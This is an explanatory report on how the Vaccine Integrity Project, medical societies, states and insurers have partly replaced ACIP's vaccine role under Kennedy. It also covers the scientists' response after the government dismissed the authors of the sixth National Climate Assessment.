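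## How does the Vaccine Integrity Project review evidence without the government?

The Vaccine Integrity Project, which CIDRAP launched at the University of Minnesota in April 2025, reviews the evidence on vaccines. It leaves recommendations to medical societies, whereas Independent SAGE made its own to ministers. The project chose this role after asking people across the vaccine system what an outside body could usefully do.

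The Vaccine Integrity Project held closed-door consultations from 11 to 22 May. *Securing the Foundation* (2025), its report on this planning phase, records a lot of doubt about copying ACIP. Some participants thought that setting up an independent advisory group would be "a complex and potentially impossible task", though they accepted that the country might need one if the federal system broke down. Others recalled that outside groups had tried to fill gaps in federal information during the Covid-19 pandemic, with poor results. They also pointed out that some of the obvious candidates, such as medical societies, take money from vaccine manufacturers.

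They also warned that an outside group's recommendations might include a vaccine that federal programmes would not pay for, and might weaken ACIP so much that the committee could not resume its role under a later government.

Meanwhile, the government was changing vaccine policy quickly. On 27 May Kennedy announced in a video of less than a minute that the government no longer recommended Covid-19 vaccination for healthy children or healthy pregnant women. He dismissed ACIP's members on 9 June and named eight replacements two days later. By the end of July the project had decided to assemble the evidence that doctors would need for the autumn vaccination season.

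### Who takes part

The project's first big review had 26 authors, none of whom was among the 17 ACIP members Kennedy dismissed. Most were academic doctors or CIDRAP staff. The best-known was Rochelle Walensky, one of four senior authors, who ran the CDC from 2021 to 2023. Oliver Brooks, a paediatrician who had lost his seat on ACIP in June, discussed the results as a panellist at the project's public meeting that August. Melinda Wharton, who used to run ACIP's secretariat at the CDC, co-wrote the project's 2026 review of Covid-19 vaccines.

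Some press reports say that medical societies created the project. They didn't, although they are its main users.

### From 17,263 papers to 511

The first review covered Covid-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes serious lung infections in babies and older people. Scott, Abers and colleagues, in *Updated Evidence Base for 2025-2026 Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Immunizations*, the manuscript of the resulting journal article, describe how they did it in 12 weeks, mostly in donated time:

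1. They registered a protocol on PROSPERO, a public register of systematic reviews, on 10 July 2025. A protocol fixes the questions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to drop an outcome because the results are awkward.
2. They searched three databases of medical research, PubMed/MEDLINE, Embase and Web of Science. For each disease they started from the date of ACIP's last full review, which was June 2024 for Covid-19, August 2024 for RSV and August 2023 for flu. They stopped at the end of July 2025.
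3. Two people independently screened every paper, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. They left out preprints, animal studies and reports on fewer than ten people. Of 17,263 references, they read 1,406 in full and kept 511.
4. They analysed pregnant women, children, younger adults, older adults and people with weak immune systems separately, because both the risk from a disease and the response to a vaccine differ between these groups.
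5. They rated each study's risk of bias and combined results statistically when at least three comparable studies had adjusted for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people.
6. They put the extracted data in a public web application, where anyone can look up the studies behind a figure.

The Vaccine Integrity Project saved a great deal of work by starting from ACIP's last review, but this means it has been updating the government's reviews more than replacing them. That works for established vaccines, and the project plans to do the same for its next reviews, of meningococcal and pneumococcal vaccines. But a new vaccine would have no earlier ACIP review to build on.

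Only 12 percent of the 511 studies were randomised trials, and the reviewers rated 55 percent of all the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Leaving those studies out hardly changed the combined estimates, which is reassuring, but observational studies rated as low-risk can still share a weakness, such as healthier people being more likely to get vaccinated.

The team presented its early results at an online meeting on 19 August, before it had finished rating the studies for bias. The slides, the Vaccine Integrity Project's *From Data to Decisions* (2025), marked the findings as preliminary. The team had counted 590 eligible studies by then and estimated that RSV vaccination in pregnancy gave babies 72 percent protection. That estimate fell to 68 percent in the final paper. Changes of that size are normal, and doctors needed the information before autumn.

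The panel that discussed the results included Marc Siegel, a medical analyst at Fox News, and Eric Rubin, the editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Rubin's journal published the review ten weeks later. Peer review there was still an outside check, but a less independent one because the journal's editor had been on the project's panel.

### What the reviews found

A vaccine's effectiveness is the percentage by which it cuts a risk. If 100 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people go into hospital, and 54 in every 10,000 vaccinated people do, the vaccine is 46 percent effective against hospitalization. The 2025 review's combined estimate for Covid-19 vaccines among adults was 46 percent from studies that followed groups of people over time, and 50 percent from studies that compared the vaccination records of patients with and without the disease.

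The adults in the comparison group had not had that season's dose, but many would have had earlier doses or infections. The estimates therefore show what one more dose added, and are of little use for comparing vaccinated people with people who have no immunity.

The project's second round of reviews, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 2 September 2026, covered 155 new studies of Covid-19, 75 of RSV and 69 of influenza. This table compares the two rounds on protection against hospital admission. "Older adults" means people aged about 60 and over for RSV, and 65 and over for Covid-19 and influenza. The 2026 figures come from a summary by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' association.

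| Immunisation | 2025 review | 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine, older adults | 56% | 53% |
| Flu vaccine, older adults | 42% | 31% |
| RSV vaccine, older adults | 79% | 69–83% |
| RSV vaccine in pregnancy, to protect the baby | 68% | 51–70% |
| Nirsevimab, an RSV antibody injection for babies | 79–83% | 64–93% |

Each 2025 figure combines several studies, while the 2026 figures are single estimates or ranges across several studies, so the drop from 42 to 31 percent doesn't show that flu vaccines got worse.

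Some of the newer estimates are also very uncertain. *COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Safety for the 2026-2027 Respiratory Season* (Lipson, Senerth and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Covid-19 vaccines are 54 percent effective among adults under 65, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 78 percent, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no protection to a lot. The estimate for older adults is more precise, with an interval from 37 to 65 percent.

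The reviewers also reported harms. The 2025 team found that Abrysvo, an RSV vaccine, was associated with about 18 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million doses in older adults. In this rare condition, the immune system attacks the nerves. The increase for a competing vaccine was smaller and not statistically significant. One study of older Americans found a small rise in strokes and mini-strokes, counted together, three to six weeks after high-dose flu vaccination. The team said this needed further investigation.

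The best-known risk of the Covid-19 vaccines is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affects young men and boys. A French study suggested that spacing out the doses makes it less likely. The abstract of *Updated Evidence for Covid-19, RSV, and Influenza Vaccines for 2025-2026* (2025) gives a rate of 1.3 to 3.1 cases per 100,000 doses in male adolescents.

That figure looks like a mistake. In the manuscript, the same numbers come from a South Korean study of adolescents of both sexes, who had 184 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart's lining) after 8.1 million doses. Boys had 82 percent of the cases. If they received about half the doses, their average rate was about 3.7 per 100,000, above the range in the abstract. The risk is still low, and the error does not change the review's conclusion. But the abstract is the part of the paper that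 most people read, and it understates the best-known harm of these vaccines in the group most at risk.

### Who turns the evidence into advice?

The AMA joined the project in February 2026. Under their arrangement, the medical societies help choose the questions, such as whether older people need a second dose of RSV vaccine. The project then gathers the evidence, updating the societies as it works, and each society writes guidance for its own patients. According to the Vaccine Integrity Project (2026), the societies can add data about particular groups, such as pregnant women. Participants disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and philanthropy pays for the reviews.

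Four societies, representing paediatricians, family doctors, obstetricians and infectious disease specialists, issued recommendations on the same day as the *JAMA* reviews. The AMA says the reviews helped inform the societies' advice.

ACIP used to do both jobs. Its Evidence to Recommendations framework starts with how serious a disease is and the vaccine's benefits and harms, which is roughly what the project covers. The next criteria are how the people concerned value those effects, whether the vaccine is a reasonable use of money, whether it is acceptable and fair, and whether clinics can deliver it.

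Those extra questions can decide what a committee recommends. In the 2023–24 season, about 825 in every 100,000 Americans aged 65 or over went into hospital with Covid-19. A vaccine that halved that risk would prevent about 410 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. In a group with a tenth of the risk, the same vaccine would prevent about 41, at the same cost per dose and with the same number of sore arms. The vaccine is equally effective in both groups, but a committee could reasonably recommend it to everyone in the first and let people in the second choose.

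The project reviews the evidence on repeat RSV vaccination but leaves the recommendation to the medical societies. One study found that protection was lower 12 to 18 months after vaccination than in the first season, while another found no significant difference. The project could report that doctors need more data, but older patients will still ask this winter whether to have another dose. The societies must weigh a possible benefit against the cost and the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

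Splitting the work this way lets several societies use one review instead of each paying for its own. The project also avoids most of the value judgements that critics objected to in David Nutt's drug ranking, and it follows the 2025 consultation's warning about competing with ACIP's recommendations. However, four societies can weigh the same evidence differently, so the arrangement depends on them agreeing with each other to match the single national schedule that ACIP produced.

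The project is somewhat less detached than the division of labour suggests. In July 2025 it announced a "rapid response effort" to counter inaccurate health information, and in its planning report it described the vaccine system as "under threat from within the federal government". It also sends comments to ACIP, and two days before the committee's December 2025 meeting it published a review of hepatitis B vaccination at birth, along with a public comment on the meeting. An organisation can review evidence fairly while it argues with a minister, but the minister's supporters will find its reviews easier to dismiss.

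### Had the official process collapsed?

When the AMA and the project announced their partnership on 10 February 2026, they said that ACIP had driven evidence-based vaccine policy for decades and that this system had "effectively collapsed". HHS press secretary Emily Hilliard called the claim "categorically false" and said that ACIP remained the nation's advisory body on vaccines. She said that outside organisations "confuse the American people" with their own analyses. Her statement appeared in *‘Fox Guarding the Henhouse’*, a hostile article about the partnership in The Defender, the news site of Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to chair.

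ACIP still had members in February 2026, so "collapsed" was too strong a word for the committee itself. It was a fairer description of how the committee used evidence, because the CDC's own scientists had reportedly been unable to present their data to it. The court ruling in March stopped the committee from meeting, and in September the AMA wrote that an expert-led ACIP had yet to return.

The charge of confusion from Kennedy's press office deserves a serious answer, because participants in the project's own consultation had also worried that conflicting messages would confuse the public. A parent who hears different advice from the CDC and a paediatrician has a real problem, even if the paediatrician is right. But keeping quiet would leave the parent with only the government's advice, which would help only if that advice was sound. HHS had also added to the confusion when Kennedy changed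 the Covid-19 recommendations by video, without waiting for ACIP.

### What the method leaves out

The project's most important gap is in safety data. ACIP's reviews traditionally included unpublished, up-to-date results from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC network that looks for side effects in the medical records of several large health care organisations. Scott and colleagues say they could not include such data because they relied on published papers. They did use the network's published research, but publication can take years. For example, a 2024 study of flu vaccination in pregnancy used records from 2004 to 2018.

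A body that waits for journals to publish studies will probably be slow to notice a new side effect. The project's planning report suggested that states could set up their own monitoring systems. These would help, but a single state would need much longer than a national network to detect a harm that affects one person in 100,000.

The delay affects the evidence on benefits too. Most of the Covid-19 results in the 2025 review were for the 2023–24 vaccine, which manufacturers had since updated twice. The second round was much faster. Lipson and colleagues searched up to 29 June 2026 and included a result for older adults from the season that had just ended.

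The reviews also include no cost analysis. The societies can consider cost, but they mostly represent doctors who treat patients, and a doctor advising one person has less reason than a public insurer to ask what else the money could buy.

The Defender's article raises a different objection, about who the reviewers are. A lawyer for Children's Health Defense complained of conflicts of interest and flawed analyses, but the article does not identify an error in the 2025 review that would support the lawyer's complaint. The article also pointed out that the announcement did not define which conflicts counted as "relevant". That criticism is fair, and the project could easily fix this by publishing a definition.

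The reviewers appear to have included no prominent critic of US vaccine policy. A registered protocol and double screening limit how much reviewers' expectations can affect the results, but they do not control how the results are worded. In August 2025 the team reported "no safety concern" about miscarriage in its slides for each of the two main Covid-19 vaccines, based on one new study. For the Pfizer vaccine, that study's estimate was close to no effect, but its confidence interval ran from a 43 percent reduction in the odds of miscarriage to a 66 percent increase. Earlier research gave better grounds for reassurance. A sceptical colleague would have asked the team to write that the new data alone included too few cases to tell, and might also have queried the myocarditis figure.

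## Who acts on unofficial vaccine guidance, and what can it not do?

The medical societies that use the Vaccine Integrity Project's reviews have persuaded more powerful institutions than any of the earlier rival bodies did. More than half the states and the main trade association of private health insurers have said they will follow the societies' advice. But American law ties money and legal powers to ACIP's votes, and states and insurers can replace only some of that money and those powers.

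### What normally follows an ACIP vote

When ACIP votes for a vaccine and the CDC director accepts the advice, the CDC adds the vaccine to its immunization schedule, a chart of who should get which vaccine and at what age. No statute requires this schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), but many federal and state laws refer to it or to ACIP.

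| What depends on ACIP | How it works | Can anyone act without ACIP? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | Doctors use the CDC schedule as a guide | Yes, they can use another schedule |
| School requirements | Each state decides which vaccines pupils need | Yes, though some states must first change their laws |
| Pharmacists' powers | Some states let pharmacists give only the vaccines that ACIP recommends | Yes, if the state changes its rules |
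| Private insurance | Most plans must cover recommended vaccines at no charge to the patient | Partly, because insurers can choose to pay |
| Vaccines for Children | The federal government buys the vaccines on ACIP's list for poorer children | No |

Some of the legal protection that vaccine manufacturers enjoy also depends on official recommendations.

### The states that switched

On 5 January 2026 the acting CDC director approved a new childhood schedule that federal officials had written without ACIP. It cut the number of diseases for which the CDC recommended routine vaccination from 18 to 11. Every vaccine stayed on the schedule, but the CDC now recommended some only for children at high risk and moved others, including the flu and rotavirus vaccines, to "shared clinical decision-making", in which parents and a doctor decide case by case.

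The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published its own schedule on 26 January and kept vaccines against all 18 diseases. Twelve other professional groups endorsed it. By 20 January, the Congressional Research Service counted 28 states, including Washington, DC, that planned to follow the academy's guidance. CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance* quotes researchers who also counted 28, but described them as states that no longer relied solely on the CDC, which is a weaker and probably safer claim. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) that the number has since risen.

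From 1995 to 2024, the academy endorsed the same childhood schedule as the CDC, so states that followed the academy in 2026 were mostly keeping the advice they already had. The Vaccine Integrity Project deserves little credit for their choice, because it had not reviewed most of that schedule.

A health department can announce in a day that it will follow different vaccine guidance, but if a state's law names ACIP, the legislature may have to amend that law. California amended its law in September 2025 to let its health department draw on medical societies' advice. California also belongs to the West Coast Health Alliance, with Oregon, Washington and Hawaii. Several north-eastern states belong to the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. The alliances can agree on joint advice, but each state has to apply it under its own laws.

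Legislators considered more than 400 vaccine bills in 2026, and only nine had become law by the end of July, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026). No state ended its childhood vaccine requirements. But not every state is moving towards the medical societies' guidance. Some have introduced measures that would make health workers follow the CDC's new schedule, and KFF found that recent changes in state policy had generally made non-medical exemptions easier to get.

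The Supreme Court has so far not limited states' power to require vaccines for school. On 3 December 2026 it turned down a Maine father's request for a religious exemption from the state's school requirements (NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026)). A state can therefore require a vaccine for school even if the CDC stops recommending it for every child.

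### Insurers and the $40 flu vaccine

In September 2025 AHIP, the insurers' trade association, promised that its members would keep covering Covid-19 and flu vaccines through the end of 2026 (CIDRAP's *US measles cases near 1,500 as new case confirmed in Chicago area* (2025)). A year later, insurers were still paying for the vaccines medical societies recommended, according to AP's *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*. This is good evidence that unofficial advice influences insurers, because they are spending money based on it. But the promise is voluntary, and patients cannot enforce it as they could a legal right to coverage.

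Unofficial guidance also works better for familiar vaccines than for new ones. On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved mFlusiva, Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, for people aged 50 and over. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, got it on his doctor's advice and had to pay $40. He said his insurer told him the vaccine wasn't covered because it had no ACIP recommendation (IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026)).

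The legal duty to cover a new vaccine starts slowly even when ACIP is working. An insurer gets at least a year after the recommendation, and the duty then begins with the next plan year. For a plan that runs from January to December, the dates work out like this:

- If ACIP recommended a vaccine in December 2026, the year would end in December 2027 and the insurer would have to cover it from January 2028.
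- If the recommendation came in late January 2027, the year would end just after the 2028 plan had begun, so the duty would start in January 2029.

A delay of a few weeks can therefore deprive patients of guaranteed coverage for a year. According to Jaxen's blog post *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, which criticizes the court's intervention, ACIP's next meeting is due on 24–26 February 2027. Even if the committee meets then and recommends mFlusiva, these plans won't have to cover it until 2029. Covid-19 vaccines are an exception, because Congress gave insurers only 15 days to start covering them.

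States can require some insurers to follow other guidance, but federal law largely stops states from regulating the health plans that many big employers fund themselves. People in those plans depend on their employer's choice until ACIP votes.

### The vaccines only the government can buy

Unofficial guidance can do least for Vaccines for Children, a programme that gives free vaccines to children who qualify for Medicaid, have no insurance, or are American Indian or Alaska Native, and to some whose insurance is inadequate. The law requires the health secretary to use the list of vaccines that ACIP establishes, so the programme couldn't buy a new vaccine on the AAP's recommendation, even if every state agreed. A state could pay for it instead, but would have to find the money.

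Children are still covered for the vaccines already on the programme's list, because ACIP adds vaccines through separate resolutions that the January 2026 schedule didn't change. But a listed vaccine can still be hard to get. In September 2025, states could not order updated Covid-19 vaccines for low-income children because neither Kennedy nor his deputy had signed off, according to a news item in KFF Health News' *Scientists find twofold rise in long covid risk in kids after reinfection*. Georgetown CCF's *HHS announces changes to recommended vaccine schedule for children* (2026) also warns that coverage is of little use if a clinic doesn't have the vaccine.

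The result is predictably unfair, because the medical societies' advice does most for families whose insurers choose to follow it and least for the poorer children Congress set up the programme to help.

### The lawsuit over Kennedy's committee

The AAP and several other medical groups sued Kennedy in 2025 over his changes to the Covid-19 recommendations for children and pregnant women. They amended their complaint as his policies changed, and in January 2026 they asked the court to block the new childhood schedule too. By early March, 14 states had also filed vaccine lawsuits.

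Judge Murphy's order of 16 March suspended all the votes by Kennedy's committee, the appointments of 13 members, and the new schedule. The CDC's recommendations went back to those of May 2025. Murphy found that Kennedy had probably broken federal procedures, but he did not give the academy's schedule any legal force.

Judge Murphy's order stopped useful work as well as harmful changes. According to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises a Guardian report, one of the suspended votes had recommended new protection against RSV, though insurers apparently still pay for it. Demasi, in *ACIP has been frozen for over 5 months*, notes that Murphy expected the government to rely on the old schedules only "for a short period". Her criticism is fair, but the judge isn't the only cause of the delay. Experts told the Guardian that nothing prevented Kennedy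 from appointing new members properly.

The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that any new committee would end up "right back in court" (The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On* (2026)). That may be true of another committee like the last one, but if Kennedy used the normal process to choose people with obvious expertise in vaccines, their committee would be much harder to challenge.

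The government appealed on 29 April. In June the medical groups opposed its request to speed up the case, saying that HHS had stalled for months. At the 6 October hearing in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court above Murphy's, one judge said he couldn't tell what authority Murphy's order rested on (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). The government therefore has a real chance of winning, but it is challenging only the suspension of the members. A victory would not by itself bring back the January schedule, although the reinstated members could vote for similar changes. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November.

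Kennedy also revised ACIP's charter, the document that sets out its duties, in April 2026 and again in May. CIDRAP reported that the second version, dated 19 May, left him in full control of the committee's membership and meetings. Former CDC director Rochelle Walensky later described a June charter, possibly meaning the May version, that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more weight on other ways to prevent disease. Even if ACIP is restored, it might not do the job it did before.

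President Trump also signed executive orders in May and August that pushed for fewer routine childhood vaccines. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) judged that the August order was unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, partly because more states had stopped tying their policies to federal advice. A president who changes the CDC's recommendations therefore changes policy in fewer states than before.

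On 30 October the CDC published a call for new ACIP members, with nominations open until 31 December 2026. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups suing Kennedy, is encouraging qualified experts to apply.

### What the societies recommended for 2026–27

Four medical societies published their autumn and winter vaccine advice on 2 September 2026. The day before, the CDC had extended its 2025 flu recommendations for another year, but it had issued nothing new on Covid-19 or RSV (NPR's *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum* (2026)). TechTarget's *Medical groups continue to diverge from CDC on fall vaccine schedule* (2026) compares the societies' advice with the CDC's existing recommendations.

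| Disease | Medical societies | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | All adults; all children aged 6–23 months; older children according to risk | For ages 6 months to 64 years, patients or parents decide with a clinician, though other CDC pages recommend a first dose for all adults |
| RSV | Adults over 75, those aged 50–74 at higher risk, and adults and adolescents with weak immune systems | Adults over 75 and those aged 50–74 at higher risk |
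| Flu | Everyone from six months, with an enhanced vaccine for people over 65 | Everyone from six months |

The societies included the new mRNA flu vaccine among the enhanced vaccines for older people, while the CDC had made no recommendation on it. They had also revised some of ACIP's older advice, including, according to AP, the timing of the RSV vaccine in pregnancy. ACIP had told most pregnant women to have that vaccine only between September and January.

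The widest disagreement is over Covid-19 vaccines for healthy younger people. The CDC's wording, "shared clinical decision-making," does not forbid them, but many people misunderstand it. In surveys that the Congressional Research Service cites, about a quarter of people thought it meant consulting their family, and nearly half thought it was up to them whether to talk to a health professional. Insurers also haven't consistently covered vaccines in this category.

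Some doctors no longer know where to send patients for reliable information. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians feel they can't direct families to the CDC, and that some now write their own material.

### "A Band-Aid"

Providers of the unofficial guidance openly acknowledge its limits. Jason Goldman, the immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, told a conference in autumn 2026 that medical societies lacked the resources to replace a working ACIP. "It is a Band-Aid, but a necessary one to stop the hemorrhaging," he said (IDSA Reporter, *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*, 2026).

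At the same session, Walensky listed questions the federal system was leaving unanswered. One was whether more babies should get an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. She also wanted research on repeat RSV vaccination for people over 75 and on Covid-19 vaccination for health workers. Medical societies can advise on these questions, but they can't direct the CDC's research or add a dose to the Vaccines for Children program.

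The public has also lost a chance to watch experts disagree. ACIP presented its evidence and voted in open meetings, whereas the societies now debate similar evidence in private, according to AP. The Vaccine Integrity Project publishes its search protocols, so outsiders can check how it gathered the studies, but they can't as easily find out why a society based a particular recommendation on them or whether any of its experts objected. The societies could fix much of this by holding their final discussions in public, which wouldn't require a statute or a minister's permission.

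The long pause has also made it harder to reconsider established vaccines. Jason Schwartz, a health policy researcher at Yale, told AP that even if there were enough good evidence to justify a new policy, there was no obvious way to make the change official. This applies whether the evidence supports giving fewer doses or more.

### Has the guidance changed vaccination rates?

Nobody can yet say how many more people got vaccinated because their state or insurer followed the medical societies. The best figures on young children come from the CDC's National Immunization Survey. NTD's *Vaccine Coverage Drops Among Young Children* reports that coverage by age two fell from one group of children to the next for several vaccines, including those against hepatitis A and chickenpox. Coverage stayed about the same for measles, mumps and rubella, and the share of children with no vaccines stayed at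 1.2 percent.

Those figures provide little evidence about the unofficial guidance. They are national, so they don't separate states that follow the AAP from states that follow the CDC. Also, most of the children would have been due for these vaccines before the two schedules split in January 2026.

Simply comparing states would not settle the question either, because states that rejected the CDC's changes may already have had higher vaccination rates, stricter school rules and parents who trust vaccines more. Researchers would need to compare how each state's rates changed after it switched, and account for new exemptions and measles outbreaks during the same period. The new federal schedule was also in force for only ten weeks before Murphy suspended it, which left little time for the states' policies to produce different results.

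The states that let pharmacists give Covid-19 vaccines based on the societies' advice offer a better test of the advice's effect. Because the rules changed on known dates, researchers could look for a jump in vaccinations after each change. But they would be measuring the effect of pharmacy access as much as the effect of the advice.

Data on childhood vaccination may also get worse. In December 2025 the federal government stopped requiring states to report some childhood vaccination figures for Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, according to GIH (2026), an organisation of health charities and funders. Many of these children get their vaccines through Vaccines for Children, so researchers can now learn less about the group that the unofficial system is least able to help.

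The US lost its measles-elimination status in late 2026, but that doesn't show that the unofficial guidance failed, because the run of measles cases began before Kennedy had changed any of the recommendations. By August, CIDRAP had counted 20 straight months of measles, which puts the start around the time he took office in February 2025, or slightly earlier.

### Plans for a new committee

The Vaccine Integrity Project does not want to do part of ACIP's work indefinitely. On 24 June 2026 it announced a study of how a future government could rebuild the official system, and promised a public report in late 2026 (Vaccine Integrity Project, 2026). The Evidence Collective, a group of health communicators, is running a related study of public trust, using surveys, focus groups and community meetings.

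The project's organisers plan to compare different kinds of advisory committee and to consult former ACIP members, insurers, patients and vaccine manufacturers, among others. They want options for protecting the committee's independence, handling conflicts of interest and keeping it running when a new president takes office. They also acknowledge the criticism that the old ACIP did not listen to dissenters early enough. Consulting manufacturers makes practical sense, but it will give Kennedy's supporters an easy objection unless the project shows clearly who proposed what.

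The hardest problem is ACIP's legal foundation. The committee exists under a general power that lets the health secretary appoint advisory councils, so a later secretary could restore the old committee and the next one could dismiss it again. Congress could make that harder by writing the membership rules into law. A future secretary could adopt most of the project's other proposals without Congress, but a successor could also drop them.

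## Can scientists replace a climate report that the law requires the government to write?

The National Climate Assessment, the US government's periodic report on how climate change affects the country, has less definite consequences than ACIP's votes, which money and legal powers depend on. Congress requires the government to write the report, but that provision doesn't require anyone to act on it. In theory, this should make the report easier for outsiders to replace than a vaccine committee, since a city engineer can use a good rainfall projection no matter who publishes it.

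### What Congress asked for

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 established a programme, now called the US Global Change Research Program, to coordinate research across more than a dozen federal agencies. The Act also tells a federal committee to send the president and Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years. Former leaders of the programme quote its requirements in Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026). The assessment must:

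- bring together and interpret the programme's findings, and discuss how uncertain they are;
- analyse the effects of global change on nature, farming, energy, land, water, transport, health and society;
- analyse current trends, both natural and human-caused, and project the major ones 25 to 100 years ahead.

Governments have often missed the deadline, and only five assessments have appeared since 1990. The fifth came out in late 2023, so the sixth is legally due in late 2027.

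City planners, farmers and judges use the assessment, according to MPR News' *White House dismisses authors of major climate report*. Water utilities consult it to prepare for long droughts, and schools use it to plan for extreme heat. The fifth edition came with an online atlas where people could look up projections for their own area. This local detail is much of the report's value, because the sea is rising at very different rates across American cities.

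For the fifth edition, a steering committee with one member from each agency set the scope and chose who would lead the chapters (NCICS's *NCA5 HISA Implementation* (2024)). Hundreds of scientists, most of them unpaid, then wrote the report. The former leaders say that nobody told the authors which research to consider, and that the public could comment at every stage.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, also reviewed the whole draft. Its *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) found that the draft met the Act's requirements. The reviewers thought the draft described the scenarios, the assumptions about future emissions that go into climate projections, better than earlier editions had, because it used plain labels such as "intermediate" and "very high". They wanted the later chapters to use these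 labels consistently. The government has since made those scenarios its main complaint.

### The government releases the authors

On 28 April 2025, almost a year after work on the sixth assessment began, the government released the report's roughly 400 authors by email, saying that its scope was being "reevaluated" in accordance with the 1990 Act. The administration had cut off the programme's funding earlier that month. Scientific American's *Trump Dismisses Scientists Writing Key Climate Report* links the decision to a proposal by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, who wanted to throw out the work begun under President Biden and help choose new authors.

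Some of the dismissed authors immediately promised to carry on, including Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University who had been working on the chapter about coasts. Four days later, the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) invited researchers to contribute to a special collection of papers across at least 29 journals in their field.

AGU (2025) announced that the collection "does not replace the NCA" but would let the work continue. It was open to any researcher, including those who had never worked on the assessment. In a later call for proposals, AGU explained that the organisers screen each submission and choose a suitable journal, which then sends it for peer review. They asked for articles that summarise research and for studies of how to design better assessments. On the project's website, *U.S. Climate Collection*, AGU and AMS describe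 the collection as a compendium of papers, not an assessment.

Brandon Jones, AGU's president, compared the collection to a library that would grow over time (Freedman (2025), in *Earth science societies take on US climate report*). The collection lacks the synthesis of an assessment, whose writers have to read the studies, decide which to believe when they conflict, and tell a mayor or a farmer what the findings mean for them.

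### "Published the report anyway"

The collection's first overview paper, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States*, appeared in September 2026, about 16 months after the societies' announcement. It identifies subjects in which research has advanced since 2023 and separates those ready for assessment from those that need more study first. It covers only selected topics and is not the missing sixth assessment, despite some headlines. Its stated aim is to lay the groundwork for future assessments by the country, the states or particular industries.

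UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*, which relays a Rolling Stone article, lists some of the report's topics, including heat and wildfire smoke arriving together, indirect economic damage, and risks to farming. The paper also states some conclusions about the climate, such as that greenhouse gases from human activity make many kinds of extreme weather more likely or more intense, but this was well established before the government dismissed the scientists.

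A county deciding how big to make its storm drains needs an estimate of how much rain will fall in its worst storms in 2060, and needs to know how far to trust that estimate. An assessment can provide both, or at least direct the county to them. A paper on research priorities can identify heavy rain as a topic that deserves a new assessment, but this helps the county only if somebody then writes one.

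A reposted article in Idaho Learning News was headlined *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026). The headline is wrong to call the paper "the Report". The Union of Concerned Scientists, whose policy director Rachel Cleetus was one of the dismissed authors and helped write the paper, more accurately calls it a "commentary". The headline is probably wrong about the scientists too. The paper draws on many people who had been working on the sixth assessment, but also on people who wrote other national and regional assessments, whom Trump had not necessarily dismissed. A member of Congress who believed the headline would see less reason to press the government for the real report.

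### The official replacement

In December 2025 Judith Curry, a former climatologist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said the administration had approached her and four colleagues about writing the sixth assessment. The five, known as the Climate Working Group, had already written a report for the energy secretary, Chris Wright, that played down the dangers of global warming. Curry expected all five to take part, but one of them, the economist Ross McKitrick, said nobody had contacted him yet, and the White House did not comment (Waldman (2025), in *It’s the gold standard of US climate research*). By summer 2026 Eos, AGU's news magazine, was describing the group as already working on the assessment.

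Ryan Maue, a former chief scientist of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, also said in December that he was working on the new report as a volunteer, with help from AI chatbots. He expected to finish most of it within weeks.

In summer 2026 the administration put Matthew Wielicki in charge of the research programme that produces the assessment. He is a former geochemist at the University of Alabama who has called climate change an "imaginary problem". Wright called him "an honest scientist who follows the data wherever it leads". The White House said the programme had served "political agendas instead of sound science", according to Spring and Waldvogel in *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program*. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University who had worked on several of the assessments, replied that Wielicki was unqualified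 and that he repeated claims scientists had already debunked.

The sceptics have made a more detailed case than the White House did. The Climate Working Group's draft *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process*, which the Union of Concerned Scientists has put online, argues that the fifth assessment broke the 1990 Act. The group wants to replace the assessment with a "National Global Change Assessment" covering a wider range of changes. This has some basis in the Act, which refers to global change, including natural change. But the National Academies had reviewed a draft of the fifth assessment and found that it met the Act's requirements. A separate draft, *NCA5 Critique Report Draft* (2025), argues that the assessment used studies selectively and gave an "excessively dire picture of climate risk".

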